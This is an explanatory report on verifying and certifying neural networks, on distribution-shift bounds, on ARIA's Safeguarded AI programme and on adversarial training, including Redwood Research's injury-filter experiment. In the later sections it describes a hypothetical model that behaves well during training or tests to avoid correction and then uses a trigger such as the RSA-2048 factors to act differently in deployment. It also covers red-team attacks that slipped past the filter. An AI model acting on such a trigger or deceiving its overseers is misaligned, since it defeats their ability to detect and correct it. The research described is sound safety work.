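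The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in D that violates the specification) or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Soundness matters more for a safety claim because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous network, while an incomplete one may leave a question unanswered.

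### A proof by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the specification requires that the output y never exceeds 2.5. The simplest method computes an interval for each unit from the intervals of its inputs. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of h₂, so y lies between 0 and 4, which is too wide a range to prove the specification.

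In fact, y never exceeds 2. The interval bound is loose because it treats the two units as independent, but h₁ can reach 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is −1.

Splitting the region tightens the bound. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, h₁ is still at most 2 but h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 3. The same bound holds if x₂ is between −1 and 0. Splitting each half in two lowers the bound to 2.5 in all four pieces, which completes the proof.

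A verifier can also split on whether each ReLU unit is on (passing its input through) or off (returning 0). The network is linear in each case, so its largest output is easy to calculate exactly:

| First unit | Second unit | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x₁ | 2 |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Off | On | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of splitting require much more computation in larger networks. A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ cases, and the number of input pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

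### From Reluplex to branch and bound

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues showed that a verifier could often avoid checking most of these cases. They tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. One specification requires that the network not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

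Reluplex searches for a counterexample to the property being checked. It writes the network as a set of linear equations, with separate variables for the input and output of each ReLU unit. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), Reluplex initially allows these variables to violate the ReLU function, then corrects them during the search. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only where these corrections don't resolve the violation. If no case has a solution, there is no counterexample and the property holds. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) reports that Reluplex could verify networks about ten times larger than was previously possible.

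The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now solved all 186 of these problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

Much of this speed comes from bound propagation, which replaces intervals with straight lines. If a ReLU unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

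ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so h₁ is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding these bounds cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. This is tighter than the interval bound of 4 because the lines account for how each unit depends on the inputs.

A bound of 3 doesn't prove that y stays below 2.5, so the verifier combines bounding with splitting, a method called branch and bound. If the first unit is off, y equals h₂, which is at most 2, so that branch needs no further splitting. If the first unit is on, the bound is still 3, so the verifier also splits the second unit and gets a bound of 2 in both cases. The proof takes three cases instead of four. In a large network, the method can skip almost all of the cases, and graphics processors can bound many branches at once.

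### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition, up from eight teams the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, whose sizes ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. The table shows five of the tools:

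| Tool | Problems solved | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 94% | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 92% | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 79% | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 78% | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 41% | 683 | 695 | 58 |

The last column includes violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample. Agate, which placed thirteenth, had 955 of these, and its developer attributes them partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

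The organisers don't know the right answer to most problems, so they can usually catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A zero in the last column therefore doesn't mean that every proof is correct. Even if all of Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs were correct, the rule of three would show only that fewer than about one in 650 of its proofs on similar problems are false. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check. People would then have to trust the checker instead of the much more complicated verifier.

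On the benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image network, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. But ACT's perfect score is weak evidence that its proofs are valid. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT, which placed tenth overall, also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

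A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but some properties let only one pixel change. It solved only 38 of 60 problems on much smaller networks, but the designers had chosen those problems partly because earlier attempts to solve them ran out of time.

Many of the regions are also tiny. In a test of indoor object recognition, the tool proved 93 of 100 properties about what happens when the camera moves, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. By contrast, a benchmark of control systems requires safety conditions to hold over the whole bounded set of possible states. The best tools solved all 12 of its problems, proving six properties and refuting six, but its networks have only two to six inputs and a few thousand parameters.

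### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier also proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for networks whose training was designed to make them easier to certify. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 200 categories. Each row shows the network with the highest certified accuracy:

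| Dataset | Largest change per pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 6.6% of the images in the first row, so the true share of robust images there could be as high as 72.6%, which would still be far too low for a strict reliability claim.

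Each proof remains valid after a distribution shift, but certified accuracy can fall, like any other average over a test set. (Bounding the error rate over a range of nearby distributions requires a different kind of certificate.)

### How rounding can break a proof

Most proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, a common number format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

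(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

A network adds many numbers to compute each output, and the order of addition can vary between computers or between runs on the same computer. *TAO* (2025) attributes this variation to how software combines operations and schedules them on the hardware.

The differences are usually tiny, but they can matter when a proof leaves almost no margin. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs on which a network was not robust even though a complete verifier had certified that it was. Szász and colleagues deliberately built networks that amplify the differences. These networks behave well as mathematical functions but behave differently in a particular hardware or software environment, and none of the verifiers tested detected this. A buyer who verifies a network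 from an untrusted supplier therefore can't assume that the proof covers the running system.

One remedy is to prove that the output stays within its limit by more than the largest possible rounding error. Another is to use fixed-point arithmetic, where engineers can bound the error, as Szász and colleagues note. The competition also has to allow for rounding. If a counterexample violates the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers accept it but don't use it to reject another tool's proof.

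### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies robustness without analysing the inside of the network. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved the guarantee that researchers now use. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value, runs the network on each copy and returns the label with the most votes. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the leading label has a probability p above one half on each noisy copy, it stays in the lead for any change to the original image smaller than

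R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the values lies. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in them. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the image only slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies, so most of the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the network switches labels at a flat boundary directly in the path of the change. After a change of size r, the leading label's probability is then

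Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is smaller than R.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so testers use a Clopper–Pearson lower bound computed from a sample. If all 10,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.9993. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.60, the largest that a sample of this size can certify. Ten times as many copies would raise this maximum only to 1.91. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so testing 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates on average.

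Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. On handwritten digits with σ = 0.5, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a certified accuracy for standard smoothing of 90.2% at a radius of 0.5, 70.6% at 1.0 and 23.8% at 1.5.

In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5. They used an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on the same design, with a classifier that is right on 88.6% of ordinary validation images. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values of a typical ImageNet input, would move each value by about a third of one brightness level, which nobody could see. Fog or a different camera would change the image far more, so the certificate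 wouldn't cover them.

### Proofs about the world

Local robustness is popular partly because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. A proof about real-world consequences also needs a model of the inputs the network will receive and the effects of its outputs.

One of the competition's benchmarks involves a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The researchers couldn't specify every possible image, so they attached a second network that generates one from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing other changes in the surroundings. Several tools solved all 60 problems, each of which required checking whether the steering stays close to a simpler formula. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

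Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending this approach to powerful AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. They argue that testing is inadequate against adversaries, who may find dangerous inputs that the testers missed, and against a system that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. In one example, a DNA synthesis machine would need a proof that the risk from a requested sequence is below a set limit.

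Critics such as Andrew Dickson reply that a proof applies to the symbols in a model, and that nobody can prove that the model matches the world. For the DNA machine, the model would have to predict what a new sequence could do in a human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Dickson also objected to promises of a zero failure rate. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British programme in this field, answered that the framework includes no such promise, since a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. The correction is fair, but the objection to the world model remains. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and assessors are 99% confident that it is. Allowing for the other 1%, they can claim only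 that the probability of harm is at most about 1%. A stronger proof would hardly change this figure, so lowering it much would require better evidence for the model, and collecting that evidence is subject to the limits of testing described earlier.

A world model that covers many possibilities instead of making one prediction can help, because the proof then holds if any of them is true. But the more possibilities the model covers, the harder it is to show that any useful action is safe. In a comment on Nora Ammann's defence of the approach, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. This objection looks decisive at present for systems that talk to people. It is much weaker for a computer chip or a power grid, where engineers already have well-tested equations.

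### Safeguarded AI and the cost of proofs

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme, running from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, to develop these ideas. The programme's original aim was to show that AI could do useful work in the physical world under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

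In late 2025 the programme cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same capabilities soon (ARIA, 2025). In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, moves the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

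According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's first priority. ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its reason, not the critics' arguments, but the change moves the work towards software, where the world-model problem is smallest.

AI has already made some of this work easier. Vibecheck's developers used the coding tool Claude Code to build their verifier in two months, and it came second in the competition. The talk *Provably Safe AI* reports that AI systems succeeded on 82% of verified-programming tasks in Dafny, a language that automates many proof steps, compared with 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those results come from older models, so current ones probably do better. A faulty AI-written proof also does little damage if a reliable checker rejects it.

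Deciding what to prove doesn't get easier in the same way. A correct proof of the wrong specification would pass every automatic check. Ammann writes that as AI produces more proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still examine carefully.

ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help write proofs for software and hardware in real use. The projects range from code on Android devices to systems that confine AI agents. Confinement is easier to specify because engineers can define which files and network connections a language model may use, whereas nobody can define mathematically everything it should not output. Engineers can then try to prove that the surrounding software enforces those limits whatever the model produces.

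## Can error be bounded for every distribution near the tested one?

Proofs of local robustness don't limit the error rate when the mix of inputs changes. Another kind of certificate does, by bounding the error rate for every distribution near the tested one. If P is the tested distribution and d measures the distance between distributions, the worst-case error within a radius ρ is

worst-case error = max of error(Q) over all Q with d(P, Q) ≤ ρ

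We can imagine an opponent who knows which cases the system gets wrong and picks the distribution Q, within the radius, that produces the most errors. The choice of distance determines what the opponent may do. (Developers can also train a model against such an opponent, but here the model is already fixed.)

### Three bounds for one test result

Suppose a system has been used 3,000 times without a failure, which gives 95% confidence that its error rate ε is at most 0.1%. In the bounds below, x is an input paired with its correct answer.

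The simplest bound adds the total variation distance to the tested error:

error(Q) ≤ ε + ρ

A radius of 0.05 therefore gives a worst-case error of 5.1%.

The second bound limits the density ratio w(x) = Q(x) / P(x). As with reweighted tests, a ratio of at most W gives

error(Q) ≤ W · ε

With W = 10, the worst-case error is 1%.

The third uses the chi-square divergence, the average squared deviation of the density ratio from 1:

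χ² = Σₓ P(x) (w(x) − 1)²

Let 1(x) again be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The density ratio averages 1 under P, so the rise in the error rate equals

error(Q) − ε = Σₓ P(x) (w(x) − 1) (1(x) − ε)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average of (1(x) − ε)² is ε(1 − ε), so

error(Q) ≤ ε + √(χ² · ε(1 − ε))

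A divergence of 0.1 gives about 1.1%. The bounds differ much more when the tested error is very low:

| Limit on the shift | Bound if tested error is 0.1% | Bound if tested error is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.05 | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Chi-square divergence of 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Density ratio of 10 | 1.0% | 0.001% |

Cutting the error rate measured in testing by a factor of a thousand lowers the bound by the same factor if the shift is limited by a density ratio, but hardly changes the bound if the shift is limited by total variation.

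These three limits do not describe equally large shifts, so the table can't show which distance is best. For that, we need to apply all three to the same shift. Suppose the tested error is 0.1% and one subgroup becomes more common:

| Distance | Bound if subgroup grows from 1% to 20% | Bound if subgroup grows from 0.01% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 19.1% | 0.6% |
| Chi-square divergence | 6.1% | 1.6% |
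| Density ratio | 2.0% | 5.0% |

The density ratio gives the lowest bound for the first shift and the highest for the second, where the subgroup becomes 50 times as common but remains small. An operator who knew the exact shift could calculate all three bounds and use the lowest.

### What each distance allows

With a total variation radius of 0.05, the opponent may replace 5% of cases with anything, including inputs that the tested distribution could never produce. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) notes that mixing in a share δ of wholly new inputs produces a distance of exactly δ. The bound still holds because it counts every new input as an error.

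Under the other two limits, the opponent can't add new inputs, because their density ratio would be infinite, and can only make existing inputs more or less common. A density ratio limit of 10 allows every error to become ten times as common. A chi-square divergence limit of 0.1 allows errors to become 11 times as common if the tested error rate is 0.1%, and 317 times as common if it is one in a million.

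None of these distances reflects how similar a new input is to an old one. If a new camera slightly changes the colours of every image, the total variation distance can reach 1, which raises the error bound to 100%.

### Certificates for black-box models

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance H, which runs from 0 to 1:

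H² = 1 − Σₓ √(P(x) Q(x))

Their bound on the error rate is equivalent to

error(Q) ≤ sin²(arcsin √ε + arccos(1 − ρ²))

as long as the two angles add up to at most 90 degrees. A tested error of 0.1% and a radius of 0.1 give 3.0%. Like total variation, this distance allows a small share of wholly new inputs, about 2% at a radius of 0.1.

The calculation requires only the model's results on a test sample, so it works for networks of any size. Weber and colleagues applied it at 99% confidence to image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and to language models on Yelp reviews and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. However, their allowance for sampling error is too large for strict error limits. With the 10,000 SNLI examples, it adds about 1.6 percentage points to the measured error rate. A Clopper–Pearson bound would add far less when errors are rare.

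To compare the certificates with actual errors, Weber and colleagues randomly changed the class proportions in CIFAR-10 and Yelp 100,000 times. The actual errors stayed within the certified bounds, but with a clear gap, partly because random changes are rarely the worst possible.

The bounds were much closer to the true error in a test with coloured digits. In the training data, digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, so the classifier learned to rely on colour. The researchers then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If a classifier makes no errors on the old colours and gets every swapped digit wrong, the formula gives exactly its true error rate. The bounds were close because this shift was nearly the worst possible for that classifier.

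### Letting the inputs move

The Wasserstein distance between P and Q reflects similarity between inputs, because it is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn P into Q. Within a radius of 0.1, an opponent could move every input by 0.1, or move 1% of inputs by 10 and leave the rest alone.

Even a tiny movement can push an image across the boundary between two labels, so a small Wasserstein distance does not by itself limit the error rate. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, solve this by making a random change to each image before classifying it. Two similar images then produce overlapping ranges of randomised images, so the classifier's average accuracy on them must be similar. If the random changes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, accuracy falls by at most

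2Φ(ρ / 2σ) − 1

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. The idea resembles randomised smoothing, but it needs only one randomised copy per image and certifies the accuracy of the whole system instead of individual predictions.

Kumar and colleagues tested such a bound on CIFAR-10 with 99.9% confidence. They measured colour shifts on a scale where doubling the intensity of one colour counts as 1. In their σ = 10 setting, an average shift of 1 can reduce accuracy by at most 4.0 percentage points. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 points would require an average shift below 0.025, which is less than a 2% change in one colour's intensity.

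Two of the certificates hold for shifts of any size. In one, the system keeps a single randomly chosen colour channel and rescales it, which removes any effect of a colour shift and gave a certified accuracy of 87.1%. In the other, it rotates all hues by a random angle, which gave 87.9% under any hue shift. These certificates don't require choosing a radius, but each covers only the kind of change that its randomisation cancels out, and they still allow an error rate of 12% to 13%.

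Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, propose a bound that engineers can calculate without randomising the input:

loss(Q) ≤ loss(P) + ρ · L

L limits how quickly the loss can change as the input moves, and a neural-network verifier can compute it. The loss must change smoothly, so the bound doesn't apply directly to error counts. In one of the paper's small examples, the model is a straight line with slope w, and L is the size of w. With a slope of 2 and a radius of 0.05, the average loss rises by at most 0.1.

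The bound does not hold for every covariate shift, although Gokavarapu and colleagues state that it does. Their proof overlooks that the right answers also vary with the input. A program that always predicts "no disease" has an L of zero, so by the formula its loss can never rise. But it will make more errors if the patients become older and more of them have the disease. The bound does hold if every input keeps its right answer when it moves, which is what Kumar and colleagues assume.

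Using a single L for all inputs also tends to make the bound very loose for deep networks. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the straight line ρ · L with a curve that flattens where the loss cannot keep growing. The curve gives tighter bounds for some common network components and works for some losses with no finite L.

### A reliability radius for one prediction

These certificates all concern an average over many cases. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) instead gives a guarantee for each prediction. Its method considers every classifier in a chosen class that fits all the training data. If these classifiers all agree on a new input, their shared answer must be right, provided the true rule belongs to the class. The reliability radius is how far the input could have been moved without affecting this conclusion.

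Suppose the true rule is a threshold on one number, and the training data contain a "no" at 3 and a "yes" at 5. The threshold must lie between 3 and 5, so all the possible classifiers agree on "yes" from 5 upwards. An input of 7 is therefore certainly a "yes", with a radius of 2, the distance from 7 down to 5. At 4 the classifiers disagree, so the system abstains.

This guarantee can fail only if the true rule lies outside the class or someone has moved the input by at least the radius. Distribution shift alone can't break it, even if the total variation distance is 1. An input of 100 is still a "yes", although nothing like it occurred in training. But if the number is the dose of a drug that helps at 7 and harms at 100, the true rule is not a single threshold and the guarantee does not hold.

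Balcan and colleagues show how to compute the radius for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary, but leave an efficient method for neural networks as an open problem. Even with such a method, the system would probably abstain nearly always, because a class of networks flexible enough to contain the true rule would probably also contain many that fit the training data but disagree almost everywhere else.

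### Who chooses the radius?

A certificate is only as good as its radius, and nobody can observe future data before releasing a system. Once some new inputs arrive, an operator could try to estimate the distance from them. The usual approach is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Michel and Näf show that

total variation ≥ (share of old inputs recognised) + (share of new inputs recognised) − 1

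This is a lower bound, but a certificate needs an upper bound. If the classifier separates old and new inputs poorly, it may only have missed the difference between them. In one of their examples, each input consisted of 12 numbers, and 1% of the new inputs came from a different distribution. With 10,000 old inputs, 10,000 new ones and the usual cutoff, the classifier did no better than guessing. With a stricter cutoff, it detected the difference, flagging 75 new inputs and 13 old ones. A shift of that size could raise an error rate from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

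A better classifier cannot solve the problem in general. Suppose every possible image was equally likely before, and the new inputs come from a randomly chosen half of them. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.5. But there are so many possible images that no realistic sample would contain a repeat, and without repeats the new sample could not be told apart from an old one. Weber and colleagues likewise describe estimating the Hellinger distance from data as largely an open problem.

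Wasserstein distances are easy to estimate when each input is a single number, by sorting the two samples and pairing them in order. When each input has many numbers, even the distance between a sample and its own distribution shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. Chu gives the rate as N^(−1/n) for a sample of N inputs with n numbers each. Halving this distance therefore takes 2ⁿ times as much data, or about 1,000 times as much when n is 10. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the factor has more than 900 digits.

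Researchers have therefore tried to set the radius from experience. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) bases it on a high quantile of forecast errors. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) bases it on how often the certificate held for batches of data. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses estimates of how likely each feature is to shift, which require knowledge of the application. These methods are reasonable when shifts recur, as in demand forecasting, but they can't establish that the next shift will be no larger than past ones.

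*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) finds that robust methods lose their protection when the radius is smaller than the true shift, and perform worse when it is much too large because they are overly cautious.

The worst outcomes can also change greatly within a small radius. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) constructs two distributions that are very close in Wasserstein distance but have very different tails. In a version with a million cases, changing two of them raises the severity exceeded once in a million cases from 13.8 to at least 18.8, while the Wasserstein distance stays below 0.00004.

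### Certified bounds and actual losses

Under natural shifts, the certified bound can be far higher than the actual error rate. On the satellite images in WILDS, one network's error rate rose from 40% before the shift to about 47% after it. If a classifier could tell the old images from the new ones, recognising 90% of each, the total variation distance would be at least 0.8, and the certified bound on the error rate would be 100%.

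A bound can also be too low if the operator measures the distance using only the inputs, because a concept shift changes the right answers but not the inputs. Including the right answers in the distance solves this problem, but measuring it then requires labelled cases from the new environment, and an operator who has those can measure the error rate directly.

The certificates are more useful before release, when no new cases exist. Developers can then calculate how large a shift the system could tolerate instead of guessing the radius. If the tested error is 0.1% and the limit is 1%, the system can tolerate a total variation distance of 0.009, a Hellinger distance of 0.048, a chi-square divergence of 0.08 or a density ratio of 10. The density ratio is the easiest to discuss with people who know the application. For example, a hospital can judge whether any patient group it has thought to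 list might become more than ten times as common.

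## Can training make a model reliable in rare and unfamiliar conditions?

If tests or certificates show that a model tolerates too little change, its developers can try to train one that tolerates more. Ordinary training does little to prevent rare disasters because it minimises the average loss, and a failure on one example in a million hardly changes that average.

### Learning with catastrophes

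In *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the problem of training a system to earn a high average reward with very little chance of ever causing a catastrophe, an event so bad that it must not happen even once. One example is a driverless car speeding up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. During training, developers can ask a judge, such as a human analyst, whether any real or imagined course of events is catastrophic. In use, the system has to act without asking because the judge is too slow.

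The judge should blame the system only for terrible decisions in situations that people could reasonably expect it to handle. If the judge considered only outcomes, the problem could be unsolvable, because some environments would produce a disaster whatever the system did.

If developers could ask the judge unlimited questions, they could search every possible situation, add each catastrophe to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until none remained. But the number of situations is exponentially large. In 2018 Christiano discussed three approaches that might avoid this search. They were adversarial training, in which an adversary looks for catastrophes and developers train on whatever it finds; formal verification, which needs a specification; and transparency, which means examining the network's internal workings. Christiano argued that a network can do harm competently only by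 using parts that training has shaped, and that those parts must be active on the training data, where developers can study them.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the average loss with an average of worst cases:

min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

θ is the network's weights, and δ is a change to the input x that the adversary picks from an allowed set Δ. For each batch of examples, an attack searches for the changes that raise the loss most, and the developers then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs.

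For a linear model, the worst change is easy to calculate. If the score is 3x₁ − x₂ and each input may change by up to 0.1, the adversary can lower the score by at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. For a deep network, the attack usually only approximates the worst change, and training doesn't repair failures that the attack misses. Several defences looked strong only because they made failures harder for one kind of attack to find, and stronger attacks broke them.

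Searching for failures is much harder when the adversary may use any input instead of a small change to a familiar one. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A search of about six months would then find 24 failures, and a search a thousand times as long would find only about ten more. A widely used system could still encounter the remaining failures.

### Describing a failure instead of producing it

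Some failures are practically impossible for an adversary to produce. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) discusses a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. The adversary can't write such an input, but someone might publish the factors while the model is in use. A model that behaved well in training only to avoid correction could use a trigger like this to tell that training was over.

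In relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed, the adversary only has to describe the situation, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". In Hubinger's version, an overseer then estimates

P(an input in use fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it fits)

and training penalises the model if the product is high. Christiano's original version has to exclude descriptions such as "an input on which this model causes a disaster", because no model could pass if they were allowed. Hubinger's version largely removes that need, because such a description adds little to the penalty if the model is very unlikely to meet such an input in use. But the overseer has to estimate the second probability without running the model on an input that fits the description. That requires tools that reveal what the network would do, and they have to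 work even on a network that has learned to deceive its overseers.

Researchers already use a simpler method, latent adversarial training. An adversary changes the model's internal activations instead of its input, and the model learns to behave well despite the change (*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, 2026). A changed activation can stand for an input that nobody has found. However, a real trigger might change the activations more than the adversary was allowed to, and some of the adversary's changes may not correspond to any possible input. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes how to reduce the computing resources needed by not retraining all of a model's parameters.

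### Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training on a task meant to resemble Christiano's problem. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used a language model that reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. They counted any new or worsened physical injury to a character as a catastrophe.

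A separate classifier estimated the probability that each proposed sentence described an injury, and the system kept drawing sentences until one fell below the threshold, which Ziegler and colleagues set at about 0.2%. The filter rejected more than half of the proposed sentences, but human raters still preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Filan points out that a story can continue in many acceptable ways, and Ziegler agrees that such a strict filter would probably reduce quality more on tasks with fewer good answers.

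The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples. The researchers then added examples from three kinds of attack:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would miss.
- GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased these to produce 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote existing examples with a software tool, which produced 4,904. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

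Without a filter, about 2.4% of sentences contained an injury. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the first classifier reduced this to 0.003%, and that adversarial training reduced it further to 0.002%. The second reduction is too small to be meaningful. In a test on 100,033 sentences, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the first and last classifiers each missed two, and one of the intermediate classifiers missed three. The exact binomial upper bound for two misses is 0.26% of injuries, about three times the observed rate. The researchers would have needed about 1.2 million labelled sentences per classifier to have an 80% chance of showing that adversarial training had halved a failure rate of 0.003%.

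Adversarial training did make failures harder to find on purpose. The table gives the average time a contractor needed to find one:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The attacks that worked on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so training had failed to remove most of its weaknesses.

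In September 2022, Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the tone of Redwood's first blog post had been "too positive". Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random samples or eliminated blatant failures. A colleague who used the tool for about 40 minutes produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass the filter.

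Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style. Most of their examples were borderline cases. The researchers had also retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could keep repeating the same tricks. The classifier was small and had not learned to label most of the adversarial examples correctly. For these reasons, Ziegler did not consider the experiment good evidence that adversarial training can't work.

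The failure rates were also measured on a narrow range of stories. Ziegler told Filan that the team had accidentally sorted the stories alphabetically before selecting some, so a large share were about Alex Rider, a fictional teenage spy.

### Attack and defence since then

Larger models learn more from each adversarial example, according to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), but training them takes more computation for the same gain. Attackers also had the advantage in all the models studied, because when defenders doubled their computation for adversarial training, attackers could keep the same success rate without doubling theirs. Extrapolating the trend suggests that defenders might gain the advantage with much larger models.

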